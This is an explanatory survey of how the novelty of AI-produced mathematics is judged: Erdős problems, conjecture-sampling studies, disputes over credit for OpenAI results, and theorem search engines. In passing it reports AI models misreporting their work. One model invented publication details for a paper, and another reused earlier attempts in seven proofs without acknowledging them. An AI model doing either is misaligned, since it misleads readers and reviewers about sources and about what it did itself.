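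This fully answers the question as Bloom's site stated it. But Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, and in this answer all the points lie on two lines. Aletheia identified the harder version but answered it incorrectly, so the team counted the result as partial. They also counted the result on problem 1040 as partial, because Aletheia answered only one of its two questions.

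None of the four, in the team's view, would make a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of student exercises.

### Rediscovery and "subconscious plagiarism"

Five responses only identified existing work. Problem 705, for instance, concerns graphs formed by taking a finite set of points in the plane and joining every pair exactly one unit apart. The question is whether three colours are always enough to give joined points different colours when the graph has no short cycles. Aletheia cited a result of Paul O'Donnell from around 2000, which gives graphs of this kind that need four colours, no matter how long the shortest cycle is required to be. For problem 1105, Aletheia invented publication details for an unpublished paper that Bloom's page already mentioned.

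The four independent rediscoveries are harder to interpret. One is problem 935, about the powerful part of a number, which is the product of the prime powers in its factorization with exponent at least 2. For example, the powerful part of $9802 = 2\cdot 13^2\cdot 29$ is $13^2 = 169$. Erdős asked, among other things, whether the powerful part of $n(n+1)(n+2)$ can exceed $n^2$ by an arbitrarily large factor.

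Aletheia used the equation $x^2 - 8y^2 = 1$, which has infinitely many solutions in whole numbers. Each solution gives consecutive numbers $n = 8y^2$ and $n+1 = x^2$ that equal their own powerful parts, so the product of these parts already exceeds $n^2$. Aletheia then showed that $n+2$ can be made divisible by the square of any prime that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 8. With $x = 99$ and $y = 35$, for example, the three numbers are 9800, 9801 and 9802, and the last is divisible by $13^2$. There are infinitely many such primes, so this square can be arbitrarily large and the answer is yes.

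The first version of the paper counted the solution to problem 935 among five new results. Then Wouter van Doorn, a contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that problem 367 is nearly identical. He had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, twelve days before the run began. On 5 February 2026 the team moved problem 935 to the rediscoveries, so the revised paper reports four new solutions and nine prior ones, up from eight.

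The result that lost its claim to novelty this way has some of the best evidence that it was found independently. Van Doorn's comment appeared after the base model's knowledge cutoff, and a scan of Aletheia's reasoning found no visit to the page. But Feng and colleagues say experts know the argument well, so the model may have learned most of it from older sources.

For problem 1089, they instead suspect "subconscious plagiarism", their term for reproducing knowledge absorbed in training without crediting it. The 1983 paper that Aletheia cited has almost the same bibliographic details as the 1981 paper that contains the solution. That evidence is circumstantial, though, because a model could have derived the answer from the 1983 theorem with only a simple construction.

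Problem 75 shows how little an audit may reveal about where a proof came from. Another of Google DeepMind's internal models proved a stronger version of the problem, which is about graphs that need uncountably many colours. The team later found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper that Erdős had co-written and the model hadn't cited. They struggled to tell from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the argument or plagiarised it. Outside experts then told them that the problem itself was misstated. Erdős had left out a condition on the size of the graph in a 1995 paper, and Bloom's site had copied his version accurately.

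### Why the count kept falling

The number of new solutions fell from nine to five before publication and then to four. Each reduction came from clarifying how the solutions related to earlier literature, not from finding a mathematical error.

Feng and colleagues found this last stage, checking for earlier solutions and for what Erdős had meant, the longest and most arduous of the project. The prior results turned up in a remark, a blog post, an old competition and a comment under a different problem. Since there could always be another in a place like these, the team's count is an upper bound on novelty. (It isn't an upper bound on what Aletheia solved, because nobody graded the 488 responses that the verifier stopped.)

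They add that human mathematicians' results are very rarely redundant like this. They attribute the difference to the simplicity of these solutions, which nobody would have paid attention to if a person had found them. This fits their broader conclusion that the solved problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure.

*From Solvers to Research* tallies the entries on Tao's wiki, using data up to 30 June 2026. It counts 57 AI solutions without significant human help for which nobody has identified comparable literature, and 24 for which somebody identified it afterwards. About 30% therefore have a later match, compared with four of the eight proofs above. The wiki figure is likely to rise as people look into the newer entries, and eight proofs are too few for the difference to mean much.

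### Questions left behind in Banach space papers

Erdős's problems are catalogued, but many more questions appear only in research papers. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, searched for such questions in the literature around Banach spaces, which are usually infinite-dimensional spaces where every vector has a length. Their software scanned the source files of papers for phrases like "we ask" and "we do not know", and queued 1,433 papers. AI agents then chose questions from the queue and tried to prove or refute them. The agents had instructions to look for prior results, especially before calling anything a full solution.

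The July 2026 totals for work awaiting human review were:

- 126 claimed full solutions and 102 claimed counterexamples
- 140 questions that another paper explicitly answers
- 116 questions that a known theorem answers by implication, once the agent has reformulated something
- 211 partial results and 14 conditional ones.

Without the partial and conditional results, there are 484 records, and in 256 of them (53%) the answer was already in the literature. The true share is probably higher, because the searches weren't exhaustive and some of the 228 claimed solutions will have prior results too. Other claimed solutions will be wrong. The authors had separately reviewed 41 results and rejected 10, but they chose which ones to read, so you can't apply that rejection rate to the rest.

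The answers by implication resemble problem 515, where a theorem about subharmonic functions settled Erdős's question after a substitution. Acuaviva and Acuaviva don't count such answers as new, but Feng and colleagues count problem 652 as new even though they describe it as an immediate reduction to the literature. Under the stricter rule, their four new results might well become three, and with numbers this small, the choice of rule matters as much as the quality of the search.

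The Banach space study also doesn't support a precise success rate. It counts papers in the queue, but a paper can contain several questions, and the agents could skip anything that looked unpromising.

### Two hundred conjectures at random

Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, avoided that problem by sampling. Their dataset, OpenConjecture, collects conjectures from mathematics preprints posted since February 2026. They picked 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200 conjectures, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the ones Sol left open, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. The models produced 70 claimed counterexamples and 55 claimed proofs, together covering 62.5% of the sample. About 84% of these claims passed a review by a fresh copy of the model that had made them, but no expert verified them.

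For the first pass, the researchers allowed web search, asked for precise citations and told the model to say if the conjecture was already settled. The median attempt made 18 search calls containing 40 queries. Some responses seemed more like literature reviews than attempts at the problem, so for the second and third passes the researchers turned search off and told the models not to discuss the conjecture's status in the literature.

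Removing search from the later passes was a sensible way to get the models to do more mathematics, but it also kept them from checking whether a conjecture had already been settled. The first-pass responses had shown that a surprising number of the conjectures were no longer open, because a revised version of the paper or a later preprint had settled them. Two rounds of filtering, by GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.4, had missed this. Three of the nine proofs in the settled group included an independent argument, so the models didn't always copy an answer they found online.

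The third pass is a rare case where the model certainly had access to earlier work, because GPT-6 Astra Pro had the two earlier attempts in its prompt. Seven of its 11 proofs built on those attempts, and the model didn't acknowledge this in any of the seven. A proof that mentions no source is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't use one.

Jenne and colleagues had a new copy of the solving model give each counterexample one of four labels: off-the-shelf (something a specialist would routinely try), standard construction, nontrivial modification or genuinely novel. It labeled about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two passes off-the-shelf and the rest standard constructions. It labeled five of the six from the third pass nontrivial modifications. These later counterexamples refuted conjectures that had survived two attempts, so you would expect them to be less routine.

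These labels depend heavily on a language model's judgement, though they agree with the researchers' own informal reading. There is evidence that models tend to understate how new research is. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested models on 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, and models generally overstated what related papers had established. The bias may be small here, because choosing one of four labels is closer to giving a direct judgement than to writing an ordinary answer. However, Zyskind tested research questions, and judging those is different from judging whether a specialist would routinely try a particular graph.

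### Loose statements and neglected problems

Some of the OpenConjecture counterexamples were single-vertex graphs or single-element groups, which the conjectures' authors had presumably meant to exclude. The model reviewers attributed a significant portion of the counterexamples from the first two passes to this sort of imprecision. Such a counterexample can be correct and previously unpublished but show only that the conjecture's wording omitted a condition.

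Formal statements reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind agent on 353 Erdős statements written in Lean and reported solving nine problems (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom checked the nine and found that they belong to seven numbered problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of these. Of the other three, one depended on which kind of density Erdős meant, one was still partly open, and one had been settled only in a variant form.

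Lists also need rechecking. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, removed a group theory problem after its own review of an earlier version showed that the answer was already in the literature.

Lists differ most in how hard people have tried to solve the problems on them. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. For 47% of the 492 conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry for the sequence lists no links or references. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random 100, with a budget of $200 per conjecture. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave the same model $300 for each of their 68 heavily studied Erdős conjectures, it resolved none. A high success rate on an obscure list may therefore be due more to how little people have worked on its problems than to the model's ability.

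Obscure lists are also the most likely to have forgotten answers. Adamczewski has some indirect evidence that this list had few. Several of the models scored no better when given the same offline library of papers as in the Erdős benchmark. Their scores would probably have improved if the library had contained many ready-made solutions. But the library stops at 2022, and the models may not have searched it well.

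## How experts judge the novelty of a correct proof

A famous problem is much less likely than an obscure one to have a forgotten answer. Anyone who proved the Riemann hypothesis would tell people, and thousands of mathematicians would recognise a proof if they came across one in an old journal. None of the famous AI results of 2026 described below turned out to have an earlier published proof. Specialists argued about which ideas in the proofs were already in the literature, and whether this was acknowledged in the announcements.

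A conjecture's fame is evidence that a proof of it is new, but not that the lemmas in the proof are new. A lemma in a little-read paper is as easy to overlook as a neglected Erdős problem, even after someone uses it to prove a famous conjecture. Judging whether the lemmas are new requires specialists who know the related papers, and their judgments depend on what they have read.

### Three results that surprised people

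The Jacobian conjecture is the simplest case, because the whole result fits in a social media post. A polynomial map takes each point to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse. For example, $(x,y)\mapsto(x,\,y+x^2)$ has determinant 1, and $(x,y)\mapsto(x,\,y-x^2)$ undoes it.

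In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable 5 found a map of three-dimensional space that has constant determinant but no inverse. TNW's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* says the post presenting it was 216 characters long. You can check such a map by expanding the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The map is a counterexample to a problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of challenges for the century, and one this short could hardly have been in print without anyone recognising it. But a bare formula contains no argument to compare with earlier ones, so experts can learn little from it about which ideas led to it.

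Erdős problem 1196 is less famous, but experts could say much more about the route its proof took. The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. Erdős asked whether the sum of $1/(a\log a)$ over such a set is at most about 1 when all its members are large. In April 2026 Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which proved that the bound holds.

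Earlier attempts at the problem used the language of probability, but GPT-5.4 Pro's proof didn't. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, says the people who made those attempts had translated the problem into probability, while Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) attributes the probabilistic framing to Erdős himself. Jared Duker Lichtman, a specialist in primitive sets, compared the proof to a chess opening that human taste had kept everyone from trying. Daniel Litt, who is critical of the hype about AI mathematics, told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

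The specialists' surprise makes it unlikely that the model copied an earlier attempt on this problem, because they would probably have known about it. Their surprise is weaker evidence that the trick itself is new, since people in another field may use it routinely.

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Square grids give many such pairs because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways ($33^2+4^2$, $32^2+9^2$, $31^2+12^2$ and $24^2+23^2$), so a grid point far enough from the edge has 32 others at distance $\sqrt{1105}$. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 turns these into unit distances. Better choices than 1105 give about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where the $c/\log\log n$ term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Erdős thought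 that no arrangement could do much better.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for a fixed $\delta > 0$. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. The company says the model brought "unexpected, sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory" to the problem, and its announcement quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying that current models can have "original ingenious ideas".

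Follow-up papers are better evidence of novelty than the quotations in a company's announcement, because the company picks the quotations. OpenAI later listed five such papers, including one that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Bloom, who had called OpenAI's October 2025 claims a dramatic misrepresentation, co-wrote that paper. If people in the area had already been familiar with the method, some of these consequences would probably have appeared years ago.

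### Sphere packing and the Mellin transform

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said finding them cost roughly $2,000 in tokens and the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The model formalised each argument in Lean. Mathematicians soon objected to how two of the ten treated earlier work.

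One concerns how densely equal balls can fill space in high dimensions. Exact answers are known in very few dimensions, so mathematicians look for upper bounds. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies found a way to get one from a single well-chosen function $f$. Write $\hat f$ for its Fourier transform, and suppose that

- $f(0) = \hat f(0) = 1$,
- $f(x) \leq 0$ whenever $x$ is at least a distance $r$ from the origin, and
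- $\hat f$ is never negative.

Now take balls of radius $r/2$ whose centres form a lattice $\Lambda$, with one centre per volume $V$. The Poisson summation formula relates $f$ on this lattice to $\hat f$ on a companion lattice $\Lambda^*$:

$$\sum_{x\in\Lambda} f(x) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{y\in\Lambda^*}\hat f(y).$$

Different centres are at least $r$ apart, so every term on the left except $f(0)$ is zero or negative, and the left side is at most 1. The right side is at least $1/V$. Hence $V \geq 1$, and the fraction of space the balls fill is at most the volume of one ball of radius $r/2$. A similar argument works when the centres don't form a lattice. A smaller $r$ gives a better bound.

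The trouble is that you have to control $f$ and $\hat f$ at once. The Mellin transform makes the relationship between them simpler. For a function that depends only on the distance $t$ from the origin, define $\mathcal{M}f(s) = \int_0^\infty f(t)\,t^{s-1}\,dt$. In $n$ dimensions,

$$\mathcal{M}\hat f(s) = \pi^{n/2-s}\,\frac{\Gamma(s/2)}{\Gamma((n-s)/2)}\,\mathcal{M}f(n-s).$$

So passing from $f$ to $\hat f$ amounts to swapping $s$ with $n-s$ and multiplying by a known factor.

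OpenAI's published account of how the ideas came together presented the use of the Mellin transform on Cohn–Elkies functions as the work's first innovation. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objects in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that it "already appeared prominently" in section 5 of a 2016 paper he wrote with Cohn. Miller doesn't dispute the theorem, and he is "deeply impressed" that Astra beat the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound, which dates from 1978. He complains that OpenAI didn't cite the 2016 paper, though it was the first hit in a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform".

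Miller also thinks OpenAI "surely" trained its models on the paper, because he sees no other explanation for the similarity between the passages. He says in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the company is running roughshod over earlier work "in a deliberate way".

The evidence for missing credit is good, and the Google search shows that the source was easy to find. The evidence for copying is weaker, because the formula above is classical and someone who needed to control a function and its Fourier transform together might well try it without having seen the 2016 paper. Closely similar wording would be harder to explain, though standard notation could account for some of it. Miller himself suggests a possible explanation that doesn't involve deliberate intent, which is that the model has absorbed the literature so thoroughly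 that it can't find the right citation.

Sources disagree about what OpenAI cited. *ThanksNOTgiving*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, says that OpenAI's paper cites Cohn and Miller once, for a preliminary step. Miller and the post may both be right, since Miller seems to have been reading the account of how the ideas came together. A citation for a preliminary step wouldn't answer his complaint about the main step.

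### The first non-sofic group

The other disputed result is in group theory. A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo. It is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as you like. More exactly, for any finite list of elements and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there must be an $n$ and a way to assign each element of the group a permutation of $n$ points. For elements on the list, combining two elements must match combining their permutations on all but at most $\varepsilon n$ points, and the permutation of every element except the identity must move all but at most $\varepsilon n$ points. The integers, for example, are sofic because you can assign each integer $k$ the rotation of a ring of $n$ seats by $k$ places, with $n$ much larger than the integers on your list.

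Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra constructed one that isn't. The key step combined ideas from two papers, which flyingpenguin identifies as a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. Kun showed that any finite imitation of a group with property (T), a strong rigidity condition, essentially breaks up into expanders. Expanders are networks where every set of up to half the points has many links leading out of it. Kun and Thom studied permutations that almost commute with such an imitation.

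Expansion tightly restricts such permutations. Let $\sigma$ be one of them, and let $S$ be the set of points it fixes. If $x$ is in $S$ and $g$ is a step along a link, then $\sigma(gx) = g\sigma(x) = gx$ for nearly all $x$, so $gx$ is in $S$ too. Few links therefore lead out of $S$, so in an expander $S$ contains either almost none or almost all of the points. Restrictions like this are useful for proving that a group isn't sofic, because you can assume that a finite imitation exists and look for a contradiction.

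The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he read it "as I would if a human had written it" and found it less novel than it had first appeared. Thom had more reason than most to resent the result, but he called it "creative and at the same time elementary". His opinion deserves a lot of weight because he knew the ingredients. Kun worked on both papers, and neither he nor Thom published a non-sofic group in the seven years after the second, so the combination can't have been obvious even to the people best placed to see it.

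Thom later asked publicly whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to the proof, and said that OpenAI had misled him about it. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reported that the company had not publicly addressed his posts.

### OpenAI's reply and the question of credit

An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper. OpenAI also revised the sentence about a decade without progress, and the magazine calls the new wording more accurate.

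The original sentence is true if read narrowly, because nobody had produced a non-sofic group and so there had been no progress on "the main result". But most readers would conclude that the field had been stuck, and Fournier-Facio argues that the papers of 2016 and 2019 show otherwise. He thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best in the paper itself to credit the ideas, and blames "the big PR machine" for the announcement. The announcement discusses attribution only to argue that people shouldn't claim authorship of a proof that an AI system generated, and doesn't discuss how the system relied on earlier authors' work.

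Scientific American attributes the non-sofic result to the model's "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces" rather than to a profound leap. The description may be fair, but it also fits a lot of good human mathematics. If a graduate student had combined Kun's two papers to build the first non-sofic group, nobody would have called it retrieval.

Leaving out the lemmas' authors matters for a different reason. A reader who doesn't know about the earlier papers will credit the model with their ideas as well as its own, and overestimate how far it got by itself. Miller thinks that when an academic proves something stunning and plagiarises details along the way, the recognition and the embarrassment "come together as a package". OpenAI should also get both.

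Announcements of new results can credit earlier work properly. When Anthropic announced a result about the zeros of the zeta function, the number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the company's post was "remarkably restrained" and gave "due credit to various previous works".

### Work that nobody had published

A famous problem is unlikely to have a forgotten published solution, but a few people may have unfinished work on it that other experts don't know about. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, is to determine whether smooth three-dimensional fluid flows always stay smooth. OpenAI released a solution in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, then published a statement about his dealings with the company.

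In his account, Alpöge was excluded because of his job at Anthropic, and Buckmaster took some remarks as threats to his career. OpenAI disputes this account, and TNW stresses that these are one participant's claims about private conversations. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the company had not used the two mathematicians' work.

Expert reading is of little help in judging whether OpenAI's proof borrowed from the unpublished work, because a specialist would need the drafts as they stood before September and a record of who and what had access to them. TNW observes that the safety of using a lab's tools on unpublished research "currently depends on believing the lab". Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a solution stronger than OpenAI's on 20 November. Their solution shows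 that they could solve the problem, but not how close they were when OpenAI solved it. Buckmaster thought the dispute mattered less than "the sheer magnitude of what frontier models can now do".

On the day Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo that tried to prove it "with no AI". Vakil explains in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months and that they had planned to polish it before telling anyone. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in the 940-page draft within hours. If the draft had been correct, a human proof of the hypothesis would have existed for months with hardly anyone knowing.

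### Sorting 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related problems. Specialists can't read that fast, so Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University used AI to make a first pass. Xie's survey, *What the Machine Invented*, covers 38 families chosen for the prominence of their problems. For each family, an AI reader picked out up to three devices that seemed central to the proof, traced how they worked, and compared them with earlier literature. It then graded each device as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear.

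One device with the top grade comes from the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals. The problem is to find a procedure that decides whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for whole-number solutions. A natural plan for extending that result to fractions was to use polynomial equations to define the whole numbers within the fractions.

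The manuscript does not use a definition. Suppose you had a procedure for fractions. Given any equation, you could try whole numbers one after another while using the procedure to run a series of tests, designed so that some test fails if there is no whole-number solution. One of the two searches always stops, so you could decide the whole-number question, which is impossible.

Many other verdicts are mixed. Xie grades the proof that $\pi$ has irrationality exponent 2 (roughly, that fractions approximate it no better than they approximate a typical number) as a "combination bordering new". Proofs repeatedly apply an established theorem somewhere unexpected. For example, a proof about Thompson's group $F$ uses a 1983 result about maps without approximate fixed points. The survey found no new foundational theory on the scale of motives or perfectoid spaces, which reshaped parts of modern geometry.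 This is consistent with what François Charton of Axiom Math told Physics World in May, that theory building was "completely out of reach right now".

"New" in these grades means only that the reader found no precedent in the literature it examined. For some families, it ran no new search and relied on the model's existing knowledge. Nobody has validated the grades independently, though specialists have since read one of the 38 closely enough to allow a comparison.

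That result is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, have real part $1/2$. The quasi version only rules out zeros with real part above some bound less than 1, and the October manuscript put that bound at $7/8$. The proof uses symmetries of cubic Gauss sums, a type of sum over remainders, to turn a family of quantities that is hard to average into one where good averages were already known. Xie's survey calls it a combination that leans towards new.

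The proof relies partly on techniques that Alexander Dunn developed with Maksym Radziwiłł. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and Lichtman calls it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Specialists therefore need not think less of a proof because it combines old ideas.

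### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as a four-page note and over 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day the organisations behind Lean and its library had certified the proof as correct (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). Nobody had yet written the argument out for human readers. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke.

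Experts are therefore sure that the theorem is true and, given its fame, that nobody had published a proof before. They know much less about how new the ideas in the proof are. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, who leads the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge's note does describe the general plan, which is an attempt to adapt Sergei Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis about the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. Stepanov builds a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counted with repetition, so if each solution counts $m$ times, there are at most $D/m$ solutions. The whole numbers, however, have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

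To study the primes up to $X$, Alpöge and Claude instead use a long chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Theta lifts are a standard tool, as are the other main components that *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps. Chaining so many lifts is the best candidate for a new idea so far. Alpöge, who is not a neutral judge, credits Claude with the length of the chain and clearly finds it astonishing. Specialists in theta lifts will need time to determine whether anyone had tried something similar.

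Early outside opinions suggest that the proof recombines existing mathematics on an enormous scale. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He recalls that in March Tao had expected a problem like this to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. If Tao was right, a new connection now looks like the more likely of the two.

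Two follow-ups should make the ideas easier to judge. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended the method within nine days and described its core in a few lines. The method gives an upper and a lower bound for a determinant built from the chained lifts. The largest terms in the two bounds match, so comparing the bounds leaves a one-sided bound on a sum over primes, which is enough to apply an old theorem of Edmund Landau. The paper also names the published results by others that it uses.

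Michael Rubinstein, who reran the Lean checks at the University of Waterloo, is writing a guide to the original proof. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page draft that includes a census of the published results used in the Lean code. The draft still reduces the central inequality to thirteen unproved hypotheses, so readers can't yet use it to separate the new steps from the borrowed ones throughout the proof.

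## Searching the literature for an earlier result

Miller found the earlier use of the Mellin transform with one Google search, because the 2016 paper contains the obvious search terms. Most of the prior results on Erdős problems were much harder to find. As *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* explains, mathematicians usually look for a result by following chains of references or guessing the phrase its author would have used. References don't help if nobody has cited the paper for that result, and guessing doesn't help if the author used another field's vocabulary.

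### Why keyword search misses prior results

The paper that settled Erdős problem 515 is about subharmonic functions and never mentions Erdős. Even experts can fail to recognise an earlier result in a paper on a different subject. In August 2025, GPT-5 was helping with a theorem about approximating a convex set by a few points, with every coordinate correct to within a constant factor. It pointed to a paper from 2000 on "approximate Pareto curves", which are short lists of near-best trade-offs between competing goals. The paper looked unrelated enough to be mistaken for a hallucination, but its proof contains a closely related covering result.

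Special cases are also hard to find, because a paper can state a general theorem without listing its consequences. In 2012, Zhang posted a proof that certain whole numbers are not congruent numbers, meaning that none of them is the area of a right triangle with rational side lengths. Zhang withdrew the preprint because the result follows from a well-known theorem of Paul Monsky. A search for Zhang's exact statement could easily have missed Monsky's more general one.

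Some results have hardly any text to search. Rogers's theorem was an unpublished remark recorded in someone else's book. A scanned book can't be searched until character-recognition software converts it to text, and formulas often come out garbled. An English query also won't match the words of a German paper, such as the one that contains most of the solution to problem 1043.

### How theorem search engines work

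A theorem search engine compares the meanings of statements instead of their words, and it indexes each theorem separately so that a minor lemma can turn up as easily as a paper's main result. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, describe TheoremSearch, which works as follows:

1. **Extract.** Software pulls every theorem, lemma, proposition and corollary out of the source files of papers, almost all from the preprint server arXiv. This produced 9.2 million statements.
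2. **Describe.** A language model rewrites each statement as a short English description without symbols, which the researchers call a slogan.
3. **Embed.** A second model turns each slogan into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. Slogans with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.
4. **Retrieve.** The same model turns the user's query into a vector $u$. The engine then ranks statements by the cosine of the angle between $u$ and each statement's vector $v$, which is $\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$. To save time, it first picks a few hundred candidates using a cruder comparison.
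5. **Judge.** Somebody reads the top results and decides whether any of them settles the question. The engine leaves this step to the user.

With a small embedding model, the engine listed the correct theorem in its top 20 results for 25% of test queries when it used slogans, but only 9% when it used the original LaTeX code.

*Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that covers older work. It contains 8.07 million statements from 435,000 journal papers published from 1826 to 2025 and from 1,900 textbooks. Most of these sources have no source files, so extracting the statements starts with character recognition.

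Matlas also replaces the slogans with statements rewritten to make sense on their own. A sentence like "under the assumptions of Lemma 2, $T$ is compact" is useless in isolation, so a language model records which earlier definitions and results each statement depends on. The software then rewrites the statements in order, starting with those that depend on no others. Each later statement includes the rewritten versions of the ones it needs.

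Neither engine covers the whole literature. TheoremSearch has little from before 1991, when arXiv started. Matlas draws on 180 journals, chosen partly by how often the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians cite their papers from 2007 to 2021. The journals also had to publish at least 100 papers in those years, so any journal that closed before 2007 is missing. These criteria are sensible for finding reliable mathematics, but they can exclude forgotten results. For example, neither index probably contains the competition paper that settled problem 397.

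### How often the engines find a known theorem

To measure recall, the share of existing results that a search finds, Alexander and colleagues asked three mathematicians to describe theorems they remembered, without looking at the index. This produced 111 queries, mostly in algebraic geometry and analysis.

| Search tool | Correct theorem in top 20 | Correct paper in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | 45.0% | 56.8% |
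| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.0% | not reported |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with search | 19.8% | not reported |
| Google, restricted to arXiv | not possible | 37.8% |
| arXiv's own search | not possible | 2.7% |

TheoremSearch did best but still missed more than half of the theorems. The test was also easier than a real novelty check, because the researchers had confirmed that every target was in the index and the query writers knew the theorem they were looking for. Someone checking an AI proof doesn't know whether an earlier version exists or how its author phrased it.

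Part of the difficulty is the size of the index. In a separate experiment on 7,356 algebraic geometry statements, the same embedding model put the correct theorem in the top 20 about 74% of the time. A larger index contains more prior results, but also more similar statements that can rank above the correct one.

Ju and colleagues report no recall measurement for Matlas. They say an early version found a key technical result that helped an AI agent settle an open conjecture. This shows that the engine can be useful, but not how often it misses a relevant result.

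### Language models as searchers

Language models can try several phrasings of a search and read the papers they find, so they should be better at finding an earlier result than a search engine that only returns a list. Their measured success varies widely between studies, depending mainly on how much searching the model can do.

In *Re²Math*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 proofs, each cut off just before a step that cited an outside theorem. The models had to find a theorem that would justify the step. Each could send one query to Google Scholar and open one paper. The source cited in the original proof was among the top 20 results in at most 10.5% of cases, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, returned a usable theorem in 7.0%.

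Wording was part of the problem. One proof needed a result about assembling Steinberg groups (groups built from matrix-like generators) over polynomial rings, but the natural query "Steinberg group polynomial gluing property" could fail to find a usable source. Even when the researchers gave the models the cited paper, the best model succeeded in only 9 of 71 cases. Models often picked a true theorem on the right topic whose assumptions didn't fit the proof. Someone checking novelty can make the same mistake and dismiss a new theorem because a similar one exists.

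These numbers understate what a thorough search can do, since a real novelty check would use more than one query. *OpenFrontiers* gave newer agents three hours and access to the live web for each of 40 recently solved problems, and graded them on whether they produced a correct proof in Lean. The best agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 27. Across all the models, 167 of 181 successes came after the agent had fetched a published solution, so the test mostly measured search.

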